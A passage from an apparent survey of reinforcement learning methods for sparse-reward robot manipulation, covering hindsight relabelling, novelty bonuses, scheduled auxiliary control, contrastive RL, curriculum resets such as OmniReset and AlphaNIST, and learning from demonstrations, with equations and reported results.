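
With relabelling, the arm therefore has to find contact with the object by chance, rather than a success. Under the stage probabilities assumed earlier, an untrained arm reaches the cube in 1 episode out of 10 but lifts it in only 1 out of 5,000, so it collects many substitute goals on the table and hardly any in the air. Andrychowicz and colleagues had this problem with pick-and-place when all the targets were in the air. They could not train a policy until they recorded a single state with the box in the gripper and began half of the training episodes from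 it. They later found that the arm could learn without starting from this state if some of the targets were on the table. Those targets presumably taught it to stay close to the box, which made accidental grasps more common.

Their set-up also made contact likely. The object lay within a 20 or 30 cm square centred under the gripper, which started just above the table in the pushing and sliding tasks. Relabelling has done far worse elsewhere. In *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026) combined it with soft actor-critic on four tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated arm tasks. It succeeded 2 per cent of the time at sweeping an object into a goal area, 0.4 per cent at pushing and at pick-and-place, and never at inserting a peg. The study did not isolate the cause, but the near-perfect results of 2017 do not extend to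 arm tasks in general.

In one phase of the 2021 Real Robot Challenge, a three-fingered robot had to carry a cube along a set path. *Towards advanced robotic manipulation* (Roldan Sanchez, 2022) reports that learning to grasp was difficult with relabelling. So one entry kept a relabelled binary reward for the cube's horizontal position and added a dense penalty for errors in height. The penalty was twice as large when the cube was too low as when it was too high. The entry's policy was trained in simulation and won that phase on the real robot.

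Rotating an object around all axes is also difficult to learn with relabelling. On simulated tasks where a robot hand turns an object, Roldan Sanchez notes that relabelling needs about 2 million steps to learn rotations around one axis. It needs more than 380 million for rotations around all axes, and the success rate then ranges from 30 to 90 per cent depending on the object.

In a reaching task, the goal is a position for the robot to reach, and the robot always moves, so every failed attempt provides useful substitute goals. *RoboBallet* (2025) trains several robots to jointly visit a set of points. After a failed episode, the program moves some of the points onto the paths the robots took. This worked about as well as a carefully tuned dense reward, so the researchers used relabelling alone.

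Romio, da Silva and Melchiades (2026), in *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*, brought this advantage to manipulation. Their learner is hierarchical: it trains several sub-policies and a further policy that switches between them. On object manipulation tasks with a simulated arm, it succeeded less than 11 per cent of the time, with or without ordinary relabelling. They then stored extra copies of each step in which the program pretends that the object had been at a place the gripper later reached. The reward became

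$$r = C\,r_{\text{object}} + (1-C)\,r_{\text{goal}},$$

where $r_{\text{object}}$ is 0 if the gripper is at the object and −1 otherwise, $r_{\text{goal}}$ is the usual task reward, and $C$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Success rose to as much as 90 per cent.

DDPG with ordinary relabelling had solved similar tasks in 2017, so the low starting figure partly reflects how hard it is to learn several policies at once. The extra term also changes the task, because it applies to real goals as well as substitute ones. This does no harm when the arm has to hold a block at a point in the air. But in a sliding task the arm has to let the puck go, and the gripper then loses $C$ per step.

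### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

The oldest kind of novelty bonus counts visits. The designer divides the states into cells, and a visit to a cell earns

$$b = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to that cell so far and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\alpha = 1$, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This is the bonus that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested. Their cells recorded the position of the box relative to the target, and they tried 44 combinations of $\alpha$ and cell size before settling on 1 and 1 cm.

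Counting breaks down with camera images, because the robot almost never sees exactly the same image twice. *Random network distillation*, a method from 2018, measures familiarity by prediction error instead. One network $f$ has random weights that never change. A second network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce the output of $f$ on the states that the robot visits, and the bonus is

$$b(s) = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2.$$

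The error is small for states like those $\hat f$ has already trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. A related method, the intrinsic curiosity module, trains a network to predict what follows each action and rewards the robot for the network's prediction errors.

In manipulation, the arm is a large source of novelty. If each of seven joints has ten distinguishable settings, the arm has 10 million postures. A robot that tried 50 new ones in every episode could earn bonuses for 200,000 episodes, and in most of those postures the gripper is nowhere near the cube. Counting only the object's position, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did, stops the robot from earning bonuses for new postures alone. But then every way of missing the cube earns the same bonus, so the robot gets no guidance until it happens to move the cube. Even after contact, knocking the cube off the table can earn as large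 a bonus as placing it on the mark.

The robot can also learn to pursue the bonus instead of the task. Suppose placing the cube earns 1 and ends the episode, and the arm already knows a familiar way to do it. If wandering through unfamiliar postures earns 0.05 per step, 50 steps of wandering earn 2.5. With a count-based bonus and $\alpha = 1$, wandering earns more than placing the cube until the robot has visited each cell about 2,500 times, when the bonus falls to 0.02 per step and 50 steps earn 1. Because this bonus is not a difference in potential, the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. The distortion is temporary, because the bonus shrinks as the states become familiar.

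Some bonuses do not shrink. If a cube tumbles unpredictably whenever the arm hits it, a network that predicts what happens next will keep making errors, and the robot can keep earning bonuses by hitting the cube. Random network distillation is less prone to this problem because the output of $f$ is determined entirely by the current state.

Liu, Trott and colleagues compared the curiosity module with a bonus based on competition between two agents learning the same task. Agent A loses 1 unit of reward for each state it visits that is close to one agent B has visited, and B gains 1 for each match, which pushes A towards places B has not visited. On four robot and maze tasks, competition did better than curiosity when each was used alone, and it added more when combined with relabelling. On 12 simulated robot tasks, adding competition improved on relabelling alone wherever there was room for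 improvement.

Liu, Trott and colleagues attribute this to the large number of states, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did for bit-flipping. They suggest that competition helps because both agents are learning the task, so the states they compete over are more likely to matter for it. They did not test random network distillation, which might have performed differently from the curiosity module.

### Separate policies for simpler tasks

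A designer can list simple events that are likely to be useful and reward those instead of anything new. The Lego rewards were also of this kind, but they were added together, so the arm could gain by holding its brick instead of stacking it. In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) kept the rewards separate. Their method, Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X), is unrelated to soft actor-critic (SAC).

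One stacking task with two blocks uses 13 auxiliary rewards, including rewards for touching something, touching nothing, moving one of the blocks, and having one block above the other or within 10 cm of it. Most are either 1 or 0. Each auxiliary reward has its own policy, which learns from that reward alone, and the main policy learns only from the binary reward for stacking. The program can compute all 14 rewards for any stored step, so every policy learns off-policy from every episode, whichever policy was in control.

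A *scheduler* selects which policy controls the arm at the start of each 18-second episode and again halfway through. If it selects the policy for moving a block and then the one for stacking, the gripper is already beside a block when the stacking policy takes over. The stacking policy is then much more likely to find a reward than if it had started the episode.

The scheduler can choose at random or learn from results. The learning version averages the main reward from the last 50 episodes for each sequence of choices, and picks a policy with probability proportional to $e^{\bar R/\eta}$, where $\bar R$ is the average for that choice and $\eta$ controls how strongly the scheduler favours the best one. With $\eta = 10$, if one choice averages 20 and another 10, it picks the first about 2.7 times as often.

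Keeping the rewards separate removes the conflict that stopped the Lego arm. A reward for holding a brick would affect only the holding policy, so the stacking policy would lose no reward by letting go. A loophole like flipping the brick would spoil one auxiliary policy and waste some practice time but could not make flipping the best behaviour for the main policy.

In simulation, SAC-X learned to stack two blocks in all five runs. It took about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms, or roughly 900 hours of motion in total. DDPG never learned the task. Riedmiller and colleagues also tested a version that trained the auxiliary policies but always let the main policy control the arm. It learned later and less reliably, so the auxiliary policies help mainly by taking the arm to useful places. On a harder task, putting two blocks into a box with a lid, SAC-X succeeded only with the learned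 scheduler. With the random scheduler, it put in only one block.

Riedmiller and colleagues then trained a real arm from scratch to lift a block. Simulations suggested that learning to control all nine joints directly would take several days of continuous practice, so they reduced the action to four numbers, three for the hand's movement and one for the fingers. The arm learned to lift the block in about 1,200 episodes, or 10 hours, and then succeeded in all of its roughly 50 test trials. In a second experiment it learned to move the block to given locations, sometimes by carrying it and sometimes by dragging it with one finger.

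The real arm, however, learned partly from dense rewards. It had no touch sensors, and to save time the team used an approach reward that increased as the arm got closer to the block. The reward for lifting also grew steadily with height, up to 7.5 cm. The robot result therefore supports using separate policies and a scheduler, but the evidence that SAC-X can learn from sparse rewards comes from simulation. *What, not how* (2020) later applied the method to an insertion task.

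SAC-X needs a designer who can guess which simple events lead towards the goal and can measure them. Riedmiller and colleagues compare SAC-X to relabelling with a fixed set of meaningful goals instead of random ones. Their 13 rewards were general enough to work unchanged when a banana-shaped object replaced one of the blocks, whereas a shaped reward would have needed retuning.

### Reaching one goal without any reward

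*Contrastive reinforcement learning* does without the list of events and the reward function. It trains a critic to recognise which states tend to follow from an action. One network turns a state and action into a vector $\phi(s,a)$, another turns a possible future state into a vector $\psi(g)$, and the score for the pair is their inner product. Training minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g^+)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g_j)}},$$

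where $g^+$ is a state that the robot reached later in the same episode and the sum runs over $g^+$ and a set of states drawn from the buffer at large. The loss is low when the critic gives the true future state a much higher score than the others.

After training, the score approximates the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio compares how likely the robot is to reach $g$ after this action with how common $g$ is among all the future states in the buffer. If an action makes the goal three times as likely as usual, its score is ln 3, or about 1.1. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores for the goal. As in relabelling, the states the robot happened to reach serve as goals, but the program needs no reward or tolerance.

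In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm the final, difficult goal in every episode, rather than starting with easier ones. The arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin, or insert a peg into a hole. A policy that acted at random never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of any of these tasks. The contrastive learner first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg, and every run eventually solved its task. Long before the first success, the arm had learned to move its hand around, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up.

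This worked considerably better than practising on easy, medium and hard goals that people had chosen. Soft actor-critic rarely reached the goal on these tasks, whether it had a binary reward, with or without relabelling, or Meta-World's dense reward. With the dense reward, its return rose during training even though it hardly ever succeeded, as in the local optima and hacks described earlier. The comparison puts relabelling at somewhat of a disadvantage, because all these baselines pursued a single goal and relabelling speeds up learning more when there are several.

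Liu, Tang and Eysenbach could not explain why the method explores so well. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They show that, under an assumption about what the critic learns, the policy in effect maximises a hidden reward, the similarity $\psi(s)^\top \psi(g)$ between the current state and the goal. At first, nearly all states look similar to the goal. When the robot visits a region without finding the goal, training lowers the similarity between that region's states and the goal, so the policy moves on to other regions. Once the robot reaches the goal, the similarity rises along the successful path, and the policy repeats that path.

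The hidden reward thus works much like a novelty bonus, except that it fades by itself and needs no weight $\alpha$. Bastankhah and colleagues tested their explanation in mazes and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where a simple table of vectors behaved like neural networks. They did not test it on a robot arm, where contact adds complications. The exploration also depends on a goal the robot can reach. When Liu, Tang and Eysenbach gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, it headed towards the goal, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored.

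The method works better with deeper networks. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) increased the depth from the usual four layers to as many as 64, and performance on simulated arm tasks rose two- to fivefold. Soft actor-critic with relabelling did not improve with extra depth. Part of the method's improvement came from better exploration, since a deep network trained only on data collected by a shallow one did about as badly as a shallow network.

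Contact remains a weak point. As Shen and colleagues explain, the object follows one rule when the robot is not touching it and another when it is:

$$y_{t+1} = \begin{cases} f_0(y_t) & \text{without contact,} \\ f_1(u_t, y_t, a_t) & \text{with contact,} \end{cases}$$

where $y$ is the state of the object, $u$ the state of the robot and $a$ the action. Contact may last only a few steps. Most of the future states that the critic trains on come from before or well after it, so the critic learns little about the moments when actions matter most.

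Shen and colleagues therefore select future states near contact more often. If $d$ is the distance between gripper and object in a candidate state and $c$ is the distance at which contact is likely, the state gets the weight

$$w = \epsilon + e^{-|d-c|/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off and $\epsilon$ keeps every state in play. On Meta-World's pick-and-place task, this raised the success rate to 57.0 per cent, from 30.5 per cent for a similar method that chose future states without regard to contact. It made almost no difference to peg insertion (43.8 against 43.0 per cent for ordinary contrastive learning) or to pushing, where the unweighted method was slightly ahead. The designer again has to supply some knowledge of the task, though only a rough contact distance.

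Shen and colleagues also trained policies in simulation to hit a moving air hockey puck into a chosen goal, then ran them on a real arm. On the real arm, the contact-weighted policy hit 12 of 20 goals and the ordinary contrastive policy hit 5. PPO and soft actor-critic, with or without relabelling, hit none. In simulation the two contrastive policies had performed almost equally well, at 50.0 and 47.7 per cent. Shen and colleagues attribute the larger gap on the real table to the contact-weighted policy hitting the puck harder and more often, which let it recover from a miss. They did the training in simulation because contrastive learning still needs too many attempts to train on a real arm.

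## Starting training episodes close to success

In simulation, a designer can start episodes close to success, whereas goal relabelling and novelty bonuses keep the robot's usual starting position and try to get more out of each failed attempt. If the cube starts in the gripper above the mark, even an untrained arm will sometimes place it, so the algorithm can use the binary reward to compare successes with failures from the first batch.

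### How success spreads backwards

Under the stage probabilities assumed earlier, an untrained arm places the cube once in 100,000 attempts. Suppose the designer first trains the arm on placing alone until it succeeds nine times in ten. The designer then moves the starting point back one stage at a time and trains the arm to the same standard on each new stage.

| Episode begins with | New stage to find by chance | Chance of success at first | Average wait for a success |
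|---|---|---|---|
| Cube held over the mark | Placing, 1 in 20 | 5% | 20 attempts |
| Cube grasped on the table | Lifting, 1 in 10 | 9% | 11 attempts |
| Gripper at the cube | Grasping, 1 in 50 | 1.6% | 62 attempts |
| Usual starting position | Reaching, 1 in 10 | 7.3% | 14 attempts |

The four waits add up to about 107 attempts. They add instead of multiplying because the arm has to find only one stage by chance at a time. It needs many more attempts to become reliable at each stage, but by then successes are common enough to learn from.

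The value function also passes credit for success back to earlier steps. After some practice at placing, it assigns a high value, say 0.86, to a cube held over the mark. If an arm that started with the cube on the table happens to lift it there, the rise in value reinforces the lift, even if the arm then drops the cube. A potential function rewards the lift in a similar way, but a designer has to write it, whereas the algorithm learns the value function from actual successes.

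### Starts along a successful attempt

Popov and colleagues tried two sets of easier starts on the Lego stacking task. In the simpler set, some episodes began with both bricks on the table and others with the first brick already in the gripper. With the binary reward, the arm still did not learn the full task.

The other set of starts came from a controller that could already stack the bricks. It ran for a random number of steps, up to the number it usually needed to finish, and then the policy being trained took over, so episodes could begin at any point in a successful attempt. With these starts and only the binary reward, every run learned a robust policy within 1 million steps, or 20,000 episodes of 50 steps each. Learning with the full composite reward and the usual starts had taken up to 10 million steps.

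The brick-in-hand starts failed even though the arm had learned grasping and stacking separately with binary rewards. The full task gave no reward for grasping, so an arm that began at the table had to reach, grasp and lift the brick by chance before it got to a state like the brick-in-hand starts. Even then, a chance grasp may have held the brick differently. Starts along a whole trajectory avoid this gap because each is only a few steps away from an easier one.

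The brick-in-hand starts did help when Popov and colleagues added the reward for grasping. Some runs then learned the full task, whereas none had with that reward and the usual starts.

### Working backwards from one finished state

The better of the two Lego methods needs a controller that can already do the task. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that needs only one example of the finished state. A program puts the simulated robot in that state and moves it at random for 50 steps to find nearby states. The robot trains from these, and the program then makes further random movements from the starting states where the robot still needs practice. This creates a *curriculum*, a series of training tasks that gets harder, with starting states that spread outwards from the goal.

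The program keeps a start for the next round if the robot succeeds from it between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. Each round uses 200 new starts and 100 from earlier rounds, so that the robot does not forget what it has learned. To generate new starts, Florensa and colleagues randomise the robot's actions instead of its position, because a small random change to seven joint angles can put the arm inside another object.

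They tested the method on four simulated tasks, two in mazes and two with a seven-jointed arm. In one of the arm tasks, the robot had to lower a ring over a 15 cm peg. In the other, it had to insert a key, turn it 90 degrees, push it forward and turn it back. With starts drawn evenly from the whole area around the goal, ordinary training succeeded about 10 per cent of the time with the ring and 2 per cent with the key. Those successes came from the easiest starts. In 14 per cent of the ring task's test states, the ring was already on the peg. With the reverse curriculum, the arm learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts.

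Florensa and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for distance from the goal. It made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened performance on the key task. The binary reward was already informative near the goal, and distance was a poor guide further away because the key has to line up and turn as well as move closer.

Changing where training episodes start does not introduce the loopholes of a dense reward. A policy that is optimal from every start remains optimal however often each start occurs, provided that each occurs sometimes. In practice no policy is optimal everywhere, so the choice of starts still affects which situations the robot handles well.

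The method also assumes that random movement can take the arm from the finished state to the usual starting states and back. That is reasonable for the ring and the key, because the arm was already holding them and never had to grasp anything. In the cube task, an arm moving randomly would soon drop the cube and then hardly ever pick it up.

### OmniReset

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, directly generate starting states for every stage, including grasping. Their system, OmniReset, takes as input which object the robot should move, where that object should end up and which region the robot can work in. It then builds four families of *reset states*, the states of the robot and objects from which training episodes begin.

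| Family | Object | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Anywhere on the table, in varied positions | Anywhere in the workspace |
| Near object | Anywhere on the table | Close to a possible grasp, open or closed |
| Stable grasp | In the air | Holding the object |
| Near goal | At or close to its final position | Close to a possible grasp |

A program samples 1,000 possible grasps on the object's surface. For the near-goal family, the simulator places the object in its final position and pushes it out with small random forces. With a peg in a hole, this produces a range of partial insertions. The program rejects states in which objects overlap, runs the simulation for a few steps to let the rest settle, and then discards any that are invalid. It does this before training and stores the results in the graphics card's memory, so starting a new episode takes very little time.

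PPO training samples starting states evenly from all four families, with no schedule that moves from easy starts to hard ones. The robot still learns in roughly that order, succeeding first from near-goal states and only later from states across the whole workspace. The starting states also don't prescribe a sequence the robot must follow. In the drawer assembly task, for example, the robot never learns to grasp the drawer firmly, but instead flips it over and pushes it into the cabinet.

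Yin and colleagues describe the method on their project page as using no reward shaping, but the reward does contain dense terms:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{success}] + 0.1\Big(1 - \tanh\frac{d}{\sigma}\Big) + 0.05\Big(e^{-x/\sigma} + e^{-\theta/\sigma}\Big) - \text{penalties}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance from gripper to object, $x$ and $\theta$ are the object's errors in position and angle, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly each term falls off. The penalties discourage abrupt movements and unsafe states. The formula and its weights are the same for every task, so the usual tuning for each task isn't needed. Yin and colleagues found that moderate changes to the weights made little difference, and they credit most of the success to the range of starting states.

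They compared OmniReset with three methods that received 100 successful demonstrations per task. Those methods made some progress when the object always started in nearly the same place, but struggled when it could start anywhere in a wide area. One of them started episodes from states in the demonstrations, much as the Lego arm had started from states along successful attempts. It often succeeded from states near the goal but not from the beginning of the task. OmniReset's starting states cover much more of a large workspace than a hundred demonstrations do, since the demonstrations follow only a few paths through it.

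To move the policies to a real arm, Yin and colleagues used each one to generate 80,000 simulated attempts and trained a second policy to produce the same actions from camera images. These are the success rates on three tasks.

| Policy and setting | Insert peg | Screw in table leg | Insert drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, simulation | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Camera policy, simulation | 55% | 44% | 84% |
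| Camera policy, real arm | 85% (35 of 41) | 56% (31 of 55) | 15% (8 of 52) |

On the real arm, an attempt counted as a failure only if a person had to step in, so the robot could drop the object and try again. That may be why the peg result was better than in simulation. The arm inserted the peg on the first try in only 22 per cent of attempts. For comparison, policies that imitated 100 real demonstrations succeeded about 2 per cent of the time on each task.

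### Choosing which starts to practise

OmniReset samples its starting states evenly, so many episodes begin in states from which the robot always or never succeeds. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) introduces *success-guided sampling*, which records the last 100 outcomes from each of 32,768 starting states and more often chooses states with an intermediate success rate. It also removes the distance terms from OmniReset's reward. The robot receives a reward for success, a penalty for unsafe endings, and small penalties for large or abrupt movements.

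The sampling rule mattered most on the hardest task, threading a nut onto a bolt through about six and a half turns. With just over a million copies of the simulation running in parallel, a Franka arm reached 70 per cent success with the new rule and 6 per cent with uniform sampling. When a different arm had to insert a rod into a hole, uniform sampling failed completely with 32,000 copies, but with 256,000 both rules reached about 98 per cent.

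The researchers also tested which starts the robot needs on the rod task. When they removed the near-goal starts, the robot never succeeded from either of the other two families of starts in three runs. When they removed the starts with the rod already in the gripper, one run collapsed, and the average success rate from loose-rod starts fell from 96 to 64 per cent. These results are strong evidence that near-goal starts can make a binary reward usable, at least for this task.

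On a real arm, camera-based policies threaded the nut in 18 of 48 attempts (about 89 per cent in simulation), inserted the rod in 30 of 49 (93 per cent) and fitted a gear in 47 of 50 (96 per cent). The success rate fell most for nut threading, the task that depends most on details of contact.

One earlier source of such losses was the simulated gripper. OmniReset had set the friction coefficient of the gripper's pads to 100, so an object stayed fixed between the fingers even in physically implausible grasps. *A Balanced Data Diet* lowered it to 2, but no further, because training was unstable at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A binary reward avoids the loopholes of a progress measure, but a robot can still exploit errors in the simulated physics.

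### AlphaNIST

*AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola et al., 2026) combined OmniReset's starts with success-guided sampling and trained one policy on 20 tasks at once, all from a standard board of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A simulated Franka arm has to thread nuts, mesh gears, insert rods and pegs, and plug in electrical connectors, and some parts are only 4 mm across. The policy receives no task label, so it has to infer the task from sets of points on the surfaces of the part, the place where the part belongs and the robot.

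The reward is the same for every task:

$$r_t = \mathbf{1}[d < 1\ \text{mm}] - c\left(\lVert a_t\rVert^2 + \lVert \dot q_t\rVert^2 + \lVert \tau_t\rVert^2\right).$$

Here $d$ is the part's distance from its fully assembled position. The robot receives the 1 only once, and then the episode ends. The other terms penalize large actions $a_t$, fast joint movement $\dot q_t$ and high torque $\tau_t$, with a small fixed weight $c$. They encourage gentle movement but don't measure progress, so a nut three-quarters of the way down its bolt earns no more than one lying on the table.

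Each entry in the bank of starts specifies both a task and a state, from a loose part to a partial assembly. The program chooses entry $i$ with a probability proportional to

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\hat p_i\,(1-\hat p_i)},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the recent success rate from that start and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps every start in use. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for illustration, the weights are as follows.

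| Recent success rate | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 |

The square root is the standard deviation of an outcome that is 1 with probability $\hat p_i$ and 0 otherwise. The program therefore favours starts whose outcomes vary most, because a policy gradient learns by comparing outcomes.

Suppose the robot never succeeds from 90 per cent of the starts, always succeeds from 5 per cent and succeeds half the time from the remaining 5 per cent. This rule gives that last group 73 per cent of the episodes, compared with 5 per cent under even sampling. When training begins, every recorded success rate is 0, so the sampling is even. It shifts once the robot begins to succeed from near-complete assemblies, and again as harder starts become solvable.

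### The comparison with dense rewards

Zhang and colleagues trained the shared policy twice, once with the binary reward alone and once with two dense terms added. One term rewards keeping the gripper near the part, and the other rewards having the part at the right angle. They also trained a separate policy for each of the 20 tasks, again with each reward. Every run used about 64,000 parallel simulations and lasted 25,000 rounds of PPO. Success rates at the end of training were as follows.

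| Training | Binary reward | With dense terms |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy for 20 tasks | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| 20 separate policies, average | 81.4% | 78.3% |

These rates cover all the kinds of starting state, including partial assemblies, so they are not success rates from loose parts alone.

The two rewards produce very different results only in joint training. With separate policies, the average success rates differ by just 3.1 percentage points, though which reward works better depends on the task. With the binary reward, separate policies succeeded at most 0.3 per cent of the time at threading an M4 nut or inserting a 4 mm peg or rod, mainly because they struggled to pick such small parts up from the table. If those three tasks contributed almost nothing to the average, the other 17 policies succeeded about 96 per cent of the time.

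With the dense terms, even the worst of the 20 separate policies, for the M4 nut, reached 45.0 per cent, and the best reached 93.6. The reward for approaching the part probably helped the robot find and grasp the smallest parts but made it somewhat worse at the easier tasks. Training on all 20 tasks together solved the same problem without dense terms, presumably because skills learned on larger parts carried over to smaller ones. Using both joint training and dense terms gave the worst result in the table.

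Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dense terms favour different partial solutions for differently shaped parts, whereas the binary reward gives every task the same objective. They did not test this conjecture separately.

The reward's incentives may also have contributed. Neither dense term depends on how far the part is from its destination, so a robot can collect both by holding the part at the right angle anywhere in the workspace. Each term has a weight of 0.01 and is added at every step. If each can reach 1 before weighting, the robot receives up to 0.02 per step, and holding the part for 50 steps (two seconds) gives as much reward as finishing. With a discount factor above 0.98, delaying completion would increase its total discounted reward. However, the separate policies had the same incentive and still reached 78.3 per cent, so the incentive alone cannot explain the collapse in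 joint training.

The comparison tested only one dense reward, with one set of weights. Zhang and colleagues describe the weights as matching OmniReset's, although Yin and colleagues list 0.1 for each dense term and 1 for success. A reward for changes in distance, a potential-based reward or a dense reward that fades out might have given a different result. The experiment shows that a common kind of dense reward can badly disrupt joint training, but not that binary rewards are better for assembly in general.

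### What more simulation changes

A separate evaluation used new test episodes limited to 15 seconds. With the binary reward and success-guided sampling, the shared policy succeeded in 38.6 per cent of episodes after training with 1K parallel copies, 78.9 per cent with 4K and 97.4 per cent with 256K. With dense terms, its success rate stayed at about 12 per cent between 1K and 4K copies but reached 77.4 per cent at 256K.

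The gap between the rewards therefore narrowed to 20 points at the largest scale. The dense terms seem to have made joint training much less efficient without making the tasks impossible to learn. Each run had the same number of rounds, so the larger runs also had far more total experience, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that rather than from larger batches.

The sampling rule mattered with both rewards. At 256K copies, sampling evenly gave 84.3 per cent with the binary reward and 34.3 per cent with dense terms. The averages come from five sets of test episodes for each trained policy, so they do not measure how much results would vary across training runs.

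Joint training was also cheaper. The shared policy with the binary reward took 410 GPU-hours, and the 20 separate ones took 16,100 in total.

### Ten parts in one episode

Zhang and colleagues then trained further policies to assemble several parts in one episode. The robot can choose the order of assembly. It earns the success reward only when all the parts are in place at the same time, and it gets no partial credit.

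| Parts to assemble | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 84% |

If each part had an independent 99 per cent chance of success, all ten would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, so the success rate on the longer task is only a little lower than expected from the extra chances to fail. In one episode, the robot dragged a distant USB connector closer, inserted a rod, and then returned to plug the connector in.

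The single-part policy also learned movements that a progress reward might have discouraged. After picking up a peg by the middle, the robot puts it down and grasps it again near one end, which leaves enough of the peg free to go into the hole. The Lego arm with a bad grip would have lost its grasping reward by doing this. Under the binary reward, putting the peg down only takes time and a little control effort.

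*AlphaNIST* is entirely a simulation study. The simulated arm has the same speed and torque limits as the real one, but the policies have not run with camera errors, delays or real friction. The real-arm results for the nut in *A Balanced Data Diet* give an idea of how much such differences can reduce performance.

### What the method requires

All these systems need a simulator that can put the robot and objects into any chosen state. With a real robot, someone would have to thread a nut partway onto a bolt and position the gripper around it before each of thousands of attempts. Even in simulation, the designer must know what a finished assembly looks like and be able to generate valid states leading up to it.

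Yin and colleagues designed OmniReset for moving one rigid object at a time with a two-fingered gripper. They warn that its grasp sampler can fail to find varied grasps on objects with complicated, hollowed shapes. Finding stable grasps in advance would be harder for two arms or a many-fingered hand, and it is not yet known whether the method extends to them.

When a robot needs to learn only part of a task, designers can limit the starting positions to that part. *Visual Sim-to-Real Learning for Robotic Insertion under Geometric Variations* (2026) trains a robot to insert steel reinforcing bars into a slotted rack. Every episode begins with the bar already in the gripper, so the robot can practise the difficult contact without first learning to grasp. In half the starts, the bar is up to about 5 cm from its final position. In the others, it is already partly in the slots. The simulator finds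 these partly inserted positions by switching off gravity and pushing a fully inserted bar back out. The paper uses 5,000 starts for each type of bar.

Choosing where episodes start replaces some of the knowledge that a designer would otherwise put into a dense reward. A badly chosen start wastes practice but does not reward the robot for the wrong behaviour. Leaving out near-goal starts can still make a task unlearnable, as happened with the rod task.

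The other main drawback is the amount of computation required. The run that produced the 98.2 per cent result took about 52 billion steps, or 66 years of robot motion at 25 actions per second. The nut-threading run with a million parallel copies was larger still. At 16,384 copies per graphics card, it would need 64 cards, so 128 hours of training comes to about 8,200 GPU-hours.

A physical robot cannot practise for 66 years, but it can start episodes partway through a task, as in the Lego experiments. Popov and colleagues point out that a human demonstrator or a partly trained policy could bring a real arm to that point and let the learner continue from there.

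## Starting from demonstrations or a pretrained policy

Starting an episode near the goal makes success likely because little of the task remains. Demonstrations can also make success likely from the usual starting position by teaching the robot to perform each stage passably. The simplest way to use them is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the policy to output the demonstrator's action in each recorded state.

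Suppose cloning raises the success probabilities of the cube task's four stages to 90, 50, 80 and 50 per cent. The arm then places the cube in 18 per cent of attempts, up from 1 in 100,000. The policy still fails too often to have much practical use, but about 80 per cent of GRPO groups of eight attempts now contain both successes and failures, which GRPO can compare using a binary reward.

Cloning alone often stops improving at about this level because a small error takes the robot into a state that no demonstration covers, where its next action is likely to be worse. Reinforcement learning lets the robot practise in the states that its own mistakes lead to.

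### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) added demonstrations to DDPG with goal relabelling. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset recorded 100 demonstrations by controlling a simulated seven-jointed arm. The program kept these in a second replay buffer, and each training batch contained 1,024 steps from the arm's own attempts and 128 from the demonstrations.

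The demonstrated steps help to train the critic like any other experience. They also give the actor an extra loss:

$$L_{\text{BC}} = \sum_{i=1}^{128} \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \;\mathbf{1}\big[Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\big].$$

Here $a_i$ is the demonstrator's action in state $s_i$ and $\pi(s_i)$ is the actor's. The last factor, the *Q-filter*, is 1 when the critic prefers the demonstrator's action and 0 otherwise. The actor's weights then move in the direction

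$$\lambda_1 \nabla J - \lambda_2 \nabla L_{\text{BC}},$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between earning reward and imitating.

If the critic values the demonstrator's action at −12 and the actor's at −15, the loss pulls the actor towards the demonstrator's action. Once the actor finds an action the critic values at −10, the loss for that state disappears. Without the filter, the loss would keep pulling the actor towards the demonstrator's many mistakes. In the sliding task, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, but relabelling still let the arm learn from the failed ones.

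Relabelling alone always failed on pick-and-place with targets in the air, as it had for Andrychowicz and colleagues. With demonstrations, the arm learned the task in about a million steps, or six hours of motion. It also learned pushing about four times as fast as with relabelling alone, and sliding about twice as fast.

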